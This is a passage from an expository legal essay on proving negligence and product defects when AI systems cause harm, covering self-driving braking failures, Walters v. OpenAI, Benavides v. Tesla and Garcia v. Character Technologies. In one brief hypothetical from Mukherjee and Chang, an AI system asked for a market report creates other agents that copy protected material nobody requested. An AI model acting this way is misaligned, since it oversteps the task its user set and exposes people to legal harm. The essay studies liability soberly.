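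As with the probe in the braking case, a sign of danger in ChatGPT's activations would not show what anyone at OpenAI knew, unless a monitor had alerted staff to it before the attack.

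## Can an explanation prove that someone was negligent?

A developer can foresee a danger without being careless. Every carmaker knows that some of its cars will hit pedestrians, but the law does not require it to stop selling cars. So the claimant in the braking case must also prove breach of the duty to take care. Breach is about how people behaved, so an explanation of the network's output helps to prove it only if it shows something about what those people should have done differently.

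### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

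$$B < P \times L$$

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. In the braking case, suppose that extra night images and testing would have cost $2 million and would have prevented, on average, half a serious injury over the life of the cars. If a serious injury is valued at $8 million, the expected benefit is $4 million. That is more than the cost, so the developer was careless.

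Courts seldom do this calculation with real figures, but they consider the same factors, which the third Restatement lists as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, largely because balls had left the ground only a few times in about thirty years.

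An explanation can help establish the figure of half an injury. Suppose the developer could have estimated that its cars would seriously injure an average of 0.6 pedestrians in scenes like the one in the accident. In the retraining experiment, more night images cut the failure rate from 90% to 15%, a reduction of five sixths, which would avoid 0.5 injuries. In the other version of the experiment, 12 of the 20 carefully trained networks still failed, so the reduction is only a third. That would avoid 0.2 injuries, worth $1.6 million, and a developer who declined to spend $2 million to avoid them was not careless.

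The same experiment therefore provides evidence of both causation and breach, but using it to show breach requires more care. Hindsight is one problem. Another is that the accident scene is a biased sample, since the expert is studying it only because the network failed there. Testing the retrained networks on many other night scenes would give a fairer estimate of the benefit, including the benefit to pedestrians who were nowhere near a van.

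The other quantities come mostly from outside the network:

| What the court has to weigh | Does an explanation help? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How the failure arises | Yes | Camera images and logs |
| How far a precaution would reduce it | Yes, if the expert tests the precaution | The developer's own trials |
| How often cars meet such scenes | No | Traffic and fleet data |
| How serious the injuries would be | No | Accident and medical records |
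| What the precaution would cost | No | Budgets and suppliers' prices |
| What other developers did | No | Industry standards and expert witnesses |
| What this developer knew | Only if its staff had the explanation at the time | Test reports and emails |

Any new dangers a precaution creates count against it. Lowering the braking threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 would have taken almost no engineering time, and the car would have braked. But cars with the lower threshold would also brake more often for shadows and signs, and the drivers behind might hit them. If the change prevented $4 million in injuries but caused $5 million in rear-end collisions, keeping the threshold at 0.50 was reasonable. An explanation of why this car did not brake cannot establish that, because the extra collisions would happen in other scenes.

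Industry practice is relevant to negligence but does not decide it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So the developer in the braking case could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors used equally few night images.

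A company's own documents may be more damaging than anything an expert finds in its network. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI can courts keep up*, claimants may cite a firm's internal AI policies and public statements as evidence of the care it should have taken. If the developer's guidelines called for 30% night images and its staff used 5%, the claimant would have a clear account of what went wrong without examining how the network processed the scene.

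### Whether a court needs to look inside the network

Legal scholars disagree about how much explanations can help prove fault. Padovan, Martins and Reed (2022) are among the most optimistic. In *Black is the new orange*, they argue that courts can decide AI cases under existing law if investigators add explanation methods to the procedures they already use for accidents. Investigators would collect the facts, reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the contributing factors and look for the root cause of each. A recorder like an aircraft's would preserve the system's inputs, outputs and internal states, and explanation methods would take the place of a witness interview.

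One of Padovan and colleagues' examples is the 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car's system detected her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. They say investigators should also ask why, for example whether the lighting was at fault or whether the system could not recognise a person next to a bicycle.

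The National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash supports them to some extent. The Board found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This links the output to an omission by the system's designers, which is much better evidence of breach than the misclassification alone. But the investigators relied on the car's recorded data and information from Uber, and did not need a method such as SHAP. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and the human operator, who had been looking at her phone.

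Padovan and colleagues go too far when they suggest that, because of explanation methods, many acts of AI systems that once seemed unforeseeable are now foreseeable. Under the approach in *Roe*, a later explanation matters only if a reasonable developer would have found it before release. Padovan and colleagues also sometimes ask whether the "AI driver" breached its duty, and they expect early cases to compare the system with a human in the same position. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian whom any driver would have seen has performed badly, but its developer may still have taken every reasonable precaution.

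Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), think courts can often decide negligence without examining the network's inner workings, because the standard of reasonable care is objective. It concerns what the defendant did and does not depend on anyone's state of mind or on how an AI system reached its decision. They apply this argument to self-driving cars and chatbots, and they expect different uses of AI to need different liability rules. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), similarly questions the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and notes that human decisions are imperfect too.

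This works well for the shortage of night images, because the developer's records would show the number of images, the test results and the cost of collecting more. It works less well when nobody knows which precaution was missing. If diagonal stripes on a van hid the pedestrian's outline from the network, a claimant who examined only the developer's conduct might never ask about stripes. An expert who discovered the effect could ask whether reasonable testing would have found it too. A court can apply an objective standard without understanding the network, but the claimant may need an explanation to know which conduct to criticise.

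### When the user cannot recognise an error

Most AI systems advise people who then make the decision. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law will struggle with these systems because their purpose is often to find patterns that people cannot see. A doctor who could reliably tell when such a program was wrong would need it much less. If a doctor follows a wrong result that looked no different from a right one, more care would not have prevented the harm, so the doctor was not negligent.

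AI could reduce injuries while reducing successful claims by a larger proportion. Suppose doctors working alone miss 100 tumours in 10,000 scans, 30 of them through carelessness. With an AI program they miss 40, and in 35 of those cases they reasonably relied on a result that nobody could have recognised as wrong. The number of injured patients falls by 60%, but the number with a claim against their doctor falls by 83%, from 30 to 5. Selbst concludes that tort law will probably need legislation requiring interpretable and transparent AI, or that society will need other ways to prevent or compensate for the injuries.

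But a patient may have a claim against the hospital, if it chose the program carelessly, or against the developer, if it tested the program badly. In England, a hospital also has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains responsible for certain work even if it gives that work to someone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects a body with such a duty to be liable for harm from an AI system even if its decision to use the system was not negligent. An injured patient would then not need to prove that the doctor should have noticed the error.

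Selbst's proposed remedy also depends on whether explanations help users catch errors. The attribution maps that Nguyen and colleagues tested hardly helped lay people spot a network's mistakes. Specialists with better explanations might catch more, but a legal requirement to provide explanations would not by itself make errors recognisable.

### Treating a system's properties as evidence of fault

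Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's observable properties as evidence about the people behind it. They match three properties with concepts the law uses for people:

- the system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent;
- its predictions stand in for foresight;
- its safety features stand in for the standard of care.

Mukherjee and Chang then draw a graph of how the developers, later modifiers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the people. They do not want AI systems to become legal persons. In one example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it creates other AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the system cannot be sued. Mukherjee and Chang want the court to examine the choices that shaped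 the system's behaviour.

Safety features are the most convincing of the three. Suppose the car in the braking case had no rule for slowing down when the score for "pedestrian" was uncertain, say between 0.30 and 0.50. An expert can observe that omission, and a person was responsible for it. The court would still have to ask how many false alarms such a rule would have caused, but it would be examining the developer's conduct.

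Predictions are much weaker evidence. A danger that the car's system calculated on the road is not evidence of what anyone at the developer foresaw, and neither is the probe's finding in the braking case. Mukherjee and Chang describe their approach as a legal fiction, and courts do use a similar fiction to attribute an employee's knowledge to a company. But an employee can understand a warning and report it, whereas a network's prediction may never reach a person. The predictions would be stronger evidence if the developer had seen similar ones in testing and ignored them.

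### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 largely concludes that ordinary negligence law can deal with harms caused by AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features of AI that the taskforce thinks create legal uncertainty: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control by users. The taskforce nevertheless finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply. Mishcon de Reya quotes its conclusion that the difficulties of proving causation are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than in other fields.

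The taskforce expects courts to assess breach by looking at what people did before the output occurred. Mandagere reports that when even the developers do not know how machine-learned software works, the focus will probably be on the data they gave it and how they tested its outputs. In the braking case, that means the night images and the tests in the dark. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found that type of failure difficult to predict.

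The taskforce suggests that experts may be able to fill gaps in the evidence on factual causation by experiment. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes this as reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios to test how the system reached its output. This amounts to replaying an incident with one fact changed, and it supports the claim that existing law can cope, but only for claimants who can run the system or persuade a court to order the defendant to run it.

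The final version of the statement also adds a discussion of material contribution, the English doctrine that helped the steelworker in *Bonnington*. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives an example in which two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts of pollution into a river and together exceed a threshold. If neither amount was enough alone, each plant is already a but-for cause, as in Halpern's example of two polluters. The doctrine is needed if either amount was enough alone, or if there were more polluters than it took to cause the harm.

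Summaries of the statement differ on how far the doctrine extends. Mishcon de Reya says it covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient alone, like those of the twenty people who pushed a bus over a cliff. Mandagere describes it more broadly, as covering several wrongdoers whose breaches together were a but-for cause of the damage. The two careless firms that supplied images for network B fit only Mandagere's description, since either firm's carelessness was enough on its own to stop the car from braking. Neither description covers a case in which one of the two weaknesses was nobody's fault.

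According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce also concludes that English law generally requires fault, except for some defective products, so its view is better read as rejecting autonomy as an excuse than as supporting liability without fault.

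Commenting on the draft, APIL, an association of injury lawyers, warned of a "justice gap" if courts treated what a system had learned for itself as breaking the chain of causation from the developer's choices. The final statement compares an autonomous system with a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain. But a parent or teacher is liable only for failing to take reasonable care of the child, so a claimant relying on the comparison must still prove breach.

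California has gone further with *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which since 1 January 2026 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by asserting that the system autonomously caused the harm. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer in the braking case therefore could not argue that the network was responsible because it had made its own decision, but could argue that a carefully trained network would also have failed, or that nobody could have foreseen the effect of the stripes. The claimant must still prove negligence, and the defendant can still use an explanation to answer the claim.

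### A court's decision on reasonable care: *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a Georgia court decided a negligence claim over an AI output without examining how the model had produced it. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open his link and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data.

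The court also found no evidence of fault. OpenAI presented evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered none about what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people. The judge replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reasoning that otherwise a developer could not operate a large language model without being liable for its errors, however much care it took.

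The only precaution that Walters proposed was to withhold ChatGPT from the public. Under the Hand formula, the burden of that precaution would have included the loss of everything useful that ChatGPT does. Walters would have had a stronger claim if he had proposed a narrower precaution. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, a non-party filed a brief urging the court to consider whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the output. An expert could test such a decision, for instance a rule that the system refuses to summarise a document it cannot open. If that rule prevented the false statement in nearly every rerun and rarely blocked useful answers, Walters would have had evidence of an effective precaution with a small burden.

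The one explanation of the output in the case helped the defence. OpenAI's expert attributed the error partly to how the journalist wrote his prompts and to his decision to ignore the warnings.

Goldman criticises the court's reliance on industry practice because a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the standard by which the court judges it. A later claimant who can show what better practice would look like could rely on *The T.J. Hooper* to challenge that standard. The *Walters* decision is a limited guide because it comes from a trial court and concerns defamation. The court also had two other grounds for dismissal, one of which was Walters's admission that he had suffered no actual damage.

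### Can it be careless to use a model that nobody can explain?

A claimant may argue that choosing an opaque model was itself the breach of duty. In *Explainable AI under Contract and Tort Law*, Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) argued that doctors and managers might soon have to use explainable models to avoid liability. A professional who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation may be unable to judge when to override it. Hacker and colleagues accepted that explainability can reduce accuracy and that the law has to weigh the two.

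In the tumour example, doctors using the opaque program miss 40 tumours in 10,000 scans. Suppose an interpretable program would miss 60 if doctors caught none of its errors. It would be safer only if its explanations helped doctors catch more than a third of those errors without leading them to reject too many correct results. If doctors caught a tenth, they would still miss 54 tumours, and choosing the interpretable program would harm patients.

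In some cases, accuracy and interpretability may not conflict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones for data in tables, such as credit records. A lender who used an opaque model for no gain in accuracy would have little justification if the model caused harm through errors that an interpretable model would have revealed. Matching a neural network's accuracy with a simple model is harder when the input is a camera image.

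Refusing to use an opaque tool can also be careless. Mills & Reeve reports the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that is highly effective at identifying tumours and available at reasonable cost. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) cautions that an AI system's better statistics alone do not determine what tort law requires. A program with excellent average results might perform poorly for a certain group of patients, and a careful doctor would want to know that before relying on it.

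Reasonable care requires professionals to understand their tools, but it seldom requires them to understand a network's calculations. According to Mandagere, the taskforce expects lawyers to carry out due diligence on an AI system, test whether it suits the task, and be able to explain how using it would benefit the client. Similarly, a doctor could know how often a program misses tumours, and in which patients, without knowing why it missed a particular one.

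In the braking case, a claim that using any neural network was careless would probably fail, because no transparent system recognises pedestrians as well. The claimant would do better to argue that the network's opacity made more testing necessary. A developer who cannot find a weakness by reading the software has to look for it through testing, and an obvious first test is whether the system recognises pedestrians in the dark.

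### Inferring negligence from the accident

A court may sometimes infer negligence even when nobody can explain exactly what went wrong. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The claimant could not show what the warehouse workers had done, but the court inferred negligence because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Courts traditionally require that the accident be a kind that ordinarily results from negligence and that whatever caused it was under the defendant's control.

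Even a carefully trained network makes mistakes, so this approach may not work for an opaque network, though it seems well suited to one. Suppose one developer in ten carelessly uses too few night images. As in the retraining experiment, their networks fail in 90% of scenes like the one in the accident, compared with 15% for careful developers. If 1,000 developers each had a network face one such scene, 90 of the 100 careless developers' networks would fail, as would 135 of the 900 careful developers' networks. Carelessness makes a failure six times as likely, but only 90 of the 225 failures, or 40%, come from careless developers. The accident alone would therefore not prove negligence on the balance of probabilities.

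If careful networks failed in only 1.5% of such scenes, the figure would rise to 87%. The inference of negligence therefore becomes stronger as careful developers learn to avoid a type of failure. A court today might reasonably infer negligence if a car drove into a large, clearly visible obstacle in daylight, but hesitate if a car failed to detect a pedestrian beside a van in the dark.

An explanation can strengthen the inference of negligence by ruling out innocent causes, such as a stone that had just cracked the camera lens. An explanation can also defeat the inference. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a coach crossed the central reservation of a Hong Kong road and hit a bus. The accident suggested negligence, but the driver explained that he had braked and skidded after another car cut in front of him. The Privy Council accepted that he had reacted reasonably to an emergency,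 and held that the claimants had the burden of proving negligence throughout. A developer who showed that most carefully trained networks also missed the pedestrian would have a similar answer.

The requirement of control is hard to meet when several firms built the system. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused the injury. The Supreme Court of California allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses responsible for him, and called on them to explain what had happened. A claimant could ask a court to treat an image supplier, a carmaker and a sensor manufacturer the same way, but courts have seldom extended *Ybarra* beyond medical cases. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024) argues that rules of evidence should address the difficulties that black-box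 AI creates for injured patients, and recommends that the United States learn from the European Union's approach.

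## Does product liability remove the need for an explanation?

A claimant who sues over a defective product does not have to prove carelessness, and jurors can often decide whether a product is defective from how it performs. The claimant in the braking case may therefore be able to prove a defect without learning why the network gave the pedestrian a score of 0.42. Proving that the defect caused the collision is harder for some kinds of defect than for others.

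### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds:

- a manufacturing defect, where the product departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was;
- a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous;
- a warning defect, where the manufacturer gave inadequate instructions or warnings.

A camera fitted at the wrong angle in the factory would be a manufacturing defect. The network's weakness in the dark is probably a design defect, because every car of that model runs the same weights. The distinction is less clear if the developer trained the network on fewer night images than its own specification required. A claimant could then argue that the network departed from its intended design, and would not have to show that a better design was possible.

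Removing the need for an explanation would be a real advantage. Dickinson (2026) explains in *Law Proofing the Future* that liability for design and warning defects has moved towards negligence, because the claimant has to show a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning. Liability for manufacturing defects has remained truly strict.

### Two tests of a defective design

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a case against Tesla, sets out the two tests Florida courts use for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product does not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced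 the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

In the braking case, jurors applying the consumer-expectation test would consider whether an ordinary buyer would expect the car to stop for a person 25 m ahead at 50 km/h. They could look at the advertising, the manual and the performance of other cars, and would not need to consider the score of 0.42. But most buyers have little idea how well a network should recognise someone beside a van at night. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California reserved the test for cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to judge the design. Florida is more generous to claimants, and in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) its Supreme Court declined to require proof of an alternative design.

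The risk-utility test needs more evidence, but an expert can supply it by comparing performance. Suppose the expert trains an alternative network on more night images and gets these results:

| | Original design | Alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in 1,000 night scenes | 60 | 15 |
| Needless braking in 100,000 km of ordinary driving | 20 times | 22 times |
| Extra cost per car | | $4 |

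The alternative prevents three quarters of the misses for little money and with few side effects. That is good evidence of a defect even if nobody can say what either network responds to. A claimant could also propose an alternative that isn't a network, such as a thermal camera or a rule that the car slows down when the score is uncertain.

### Whether the defect caused this collision

A network that misses fewer pedestrians on average might still have missed the claimant. Suppose the alternative network detects 48 of the 60 pedestrians that the original missed. If the car kept no image of the accident and the scene was typical of the original network's misses, there is an 80% chance that the alternative would have detected the claimant. If the image survives, the expert can run the alternative network on it. A score of 0.47 would be strong evidence against the claim, however well the alternative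 did on other images.

Causation is easier to prove under the consumer-expectation test, because the test defines the defect as a failure to perform as consumers expect. If the defect was the failure to brake, a car without it would have braked, and braking at 25 m would have prevented the collision. The claimant does not need to prove the developer's choices (link 1) or the reasons for the output (link 2). This works only if jurors accept that consumers expected the car to brake in that scene.

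To prove causation in a warning claim, the claimant has to show that a better warning would have changed what someone did. The pedestrian never saw the car's manual, so the claimant would need evidence that the driver would have acted differently.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Courts sometimes infer a defect from a malfunction alone. Under the third Restatement, a claimant need not identify the defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. Dickinson cites litigation over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated. In 2013 a federal court let the claims proceed although the claimants' expert could not identify with certainty any software bug that would open the throttle. In *Russell v. Whirlpool* (2012), circumstantial evidence was enough for a jury to infer that a refrigerator had caused a fire.

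A car that works as designed does not accelerate by itself, so sudden acceleration is good evidence of a defect. A missed pedestrian is weaker evidence of a defect, just as it is weaker evidence of negligence, because even a good network misses some. Suppose the best feasible network would miss two pedestrians in every 1,000, and the car's network misses those two and one more. Only one miss in three is due to the inferior design. The inference from a miss to a defect would succeed only if the car's network missed more than twice as many pedestrians as the best feasible one. A claimant who can prove those rates is already comparing two designs rather than relying on the malfunction alone.

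Dickinson gives several examples of failures that are hard to trace, including a truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its network classified the stopped cars as background, and a delivery vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian in low light. The inference of a defect is much stronger for the truck, because hardly any well-designed truck would drive into a visible queue of cars.

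### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the crash and the claims

On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee's Tesla Model S hit the Tahoe, which struck them both, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo. McGee had switched on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to drive at 62 mph. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and drove through a stop sign and a flashing red light.

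The system in McGee's car detected the stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never applied the emergency brakes. The failure came after detection, at link 3 (from output to action), whereas in the braking case the network fails to recognise the pedestrian. A map of the pixels that led the system to detect the pedestrian would not have explained why the car failed to warn or brake.

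Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. The claims for defective design and inadequate warnings went to trial. The claimants had three main criticisms of the design:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The manual limited its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane county road.
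- The car judged whether drivers were paying attention by the force on the steering wheel. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel.
- The car detected obstacles without warning the driver or braking.

Tesla objected that Mary Cummings, an expert for the claimants, did not know enough about how Autopilot interacted with the warning and braking systems. The claimants themselves called the relationship between these systems "opaque". Judge Bloom ruled that an explanation of how the systems interacted was "unnecessary", because an expert can testify that a product did not perform as a reasonable consumer would have expected. Abraham and Sharkey make a similar point about negligence.

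The claimants' other expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, did offer an informal explanation. He thought the car probably failed to brake because of the Tahoe's orientation, visual noise, the lighting, a lack of information about lanes and free space, and the car's speed. Bloom held that these reasons did not affect whether the jury could hear Moore's opinion that the design was defective. Neither side's pre-trial evidence appears to have included feature attribution, a search for counterfactuals or experiments on a network's internal workings.

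Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, came closer to replaying the accident. He ran test cars at about 60 mph, at night, towards the side of a parked Tahoe. Bloom admitted these tests but excluded others Harrington had run in daylight at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. The test cars had driver assistance switched off. The parties disagreed about how far McGee had overridden Autopilot, so Bloom let the jury decide whether the tests matched the accident in that respect.

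### The evidence on causation

Tesla argued before the trial that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot and that a distracted driver had caused it, according to Fortune (2025). To answer this, the claimants needed evidence about the driver, McGee, more than about the car.

When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. The car's logs recorded 23 strikeouts for McGee in three months, including one earlier on the day of the crash. He usually pulled over, put the car in park and had Autopilot running again within a few minutes. Moore argued that suspending Autopilot for a week after each strikeout would have prevented the crash.

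Tesla replied that nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in force that day, since a stricter rule would have changed when the strikeouts happened. Bloom reasoned that McGee would either have paid more attention to avoid losing Autopilot, or have carried on as before and probably been under suspension.

That reasoning is incomplete, because McGee could have dropped his phone and looked down while driving without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say he would not have used it. Bloom did not require certainty. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and a jury could infer that he would have watched the road more carefully without it. No explanation of a network's output could have shown what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

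The warning claim had a similar problem, because McGee had not read the manual. In Florida, a user's failure to read a warning usually defeats a claim that its wording was inadequate. Bloom let the claim proceed because the warnings might have been too hard to find on the car's touchscreen. She also found that the messages on the display told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

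### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

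It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have recovered nothing.

The design and warning claims do not depend on fault, but more than four fifths of the award is punitive damages, which in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that such damages are inappropriate when a manufacturer has complied with industry standards and someone else was mainly to blame.

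The appeal was pending in July 2026 before the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the alleged failure to warn did not cause the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's driving. It also argues that a system that braked for hazards outside the car's lane would sometimes have braked for nothing, which could have caused rear-end collisions.

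These are good arguments against the claim that the car should have braked, since Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge available at the time of manufacture. They are weaker against the claim that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla's expert accepted that the company could have done so in 2019, and General Motors already restricted its system. Tesla disputes the comparison, arguing that the General Motors system needed more safeguards because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Proving causation for the road-restriction claim also requires the most guessing about how McGee would have behaved.

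### Design and content in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A chatbot's harmful output consists of words, and a defendant can argue that product liability does not cover them. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. It treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. One alleged design defect was that the app did not check users' ages.

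A claimant can prove that an app had no age check without knowing how the network produced its words, but must also prove that a check would have protected the child. If the claimant instead complains that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, the company can reply that the complaint is about expression. An explanation might then help by showing that the harmful messages resulted from a design choice, such as the developer's decision to reward the network in training for prolonging conversations.

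Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. No court decided whether the app's design caused the death.

### What engineers could supply

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, match the information that engineers could provide with what a claimant has to prove:

| Element | What engineers could supply |
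|---|---|
| Defect | Whether a sensor or other hardware failed, whether the developer had trained the system for the conditions it met, and how often the whole fleet fails |
| Fault of the user | When the user could rely on the system, what information they had for checking it, and whether they could override it |
| Causation | A reconstruction of the conditions that made the system fail |

Much of this evidence, such as fleet failure rates, does not explain an individual output. Those rates would help a court decide whether missing a pedestrian was an error that even the best feasible network would sometimes make. Buiten and colleagues accept that a court may not always need to know in detail what happened inside the system.

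They also suggest that courts may want to know what explanations the user received before and during the journey. This was important evidence in *Benavides*. A little over a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. He received no other alert until Autopilot shut down, 1.65 seconds before the impact.

Buiten and colleagues are wary of counterfactual explanations because current techniques do not reliably separate causation from correlation. This problem matters less when an expert changes one input and reruns the network than when the expert makes claims about the world outside the network.

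They also propose that courts could treat a system as defective if a more explainable design was feasible. Such a claim would often fail on causation. Even if a car's error could be explained perfectly afterwards, the car would still have hit the pedestrian. A more explainable design would prevent harm only if it helped someone act in time, for example by helping a doctor recognise a wrong diagnosis. In the braking case, there was less than a second to respond.

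### Liability without proof of a defect

Legislators or courts could go further and make companies liable for harm from their AI systems without proof of a defect. Dickinson generally opposes new laws for new technologies, but considers true strict liability "a viable path" for AI systems that physically injure users or bystanders. He cites Matthew Wansley, who suggests it for every automated vehicle crash, and David Vladeck, who proposes it for fully autonomous machines when nobody can assign fault.

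Under Wansley's rule, the pedestrian in the braking case would need to prove little more than that the car had hit them. The rule would help a patient less if a program that reads medical scans missed their tumour. The patient was already ill, and would still have to prove that a correct result would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome.

Dickinson is open to alternatives to strict liability. He describes Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for the humans and AI systems that perform the task. Suppose people drive 90% of all miles and injure two people per million miles, while AI systems drive the rest and injure one per million miles. The weighted average is 1.9, so a system that injured 1.5 people per million miles would be reasonable. A court could apply this test without any explanation of the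 accident, but a pedestrian injured by the system might receive no compensation, even if any human driver would have seen them.

In the abstract of his paper *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld doubts that strict liability would benefit the people it is meant to protect. He writes that many scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI because they think opacity will usually make negligence or a defect too hard to prove. He objects that they overlook the cost of insurance. Many victims already have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance would often cover the same losses again, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

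Suppose strict liability added $50 to the price of a car, of which $30 paid for medical costs that victims' own insurance already covered and $20 paid for compensation they did not have before. Car buyers would then gain overall only if the rule also prevented more than $30 worth of injuries per car.

Only data can show whether the real figures look like this, and they will vary with how people pay for health care. For example, there is less duplication if health insurers can recover their costs from the company's insurer. The argument also works better for car buyers than for pedestrians, since someone who never buys a car can receive the compensation without paying the higher price.

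In *Benavides*, the claimants persuaded a jury that the design was defective without explaining the car's software, so the belief that opacity usually prevents proof also looks too pessimistic. But the verdict came more than four years after they filed the first suit, and they relied on two experts and detailed logs from the car. A claimant with a smaller injury might not be able to afford such a case, which is a reason to consider strict liability even where proof is possible.

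## Can a claimant obtain this evidence, and would a court accept it?

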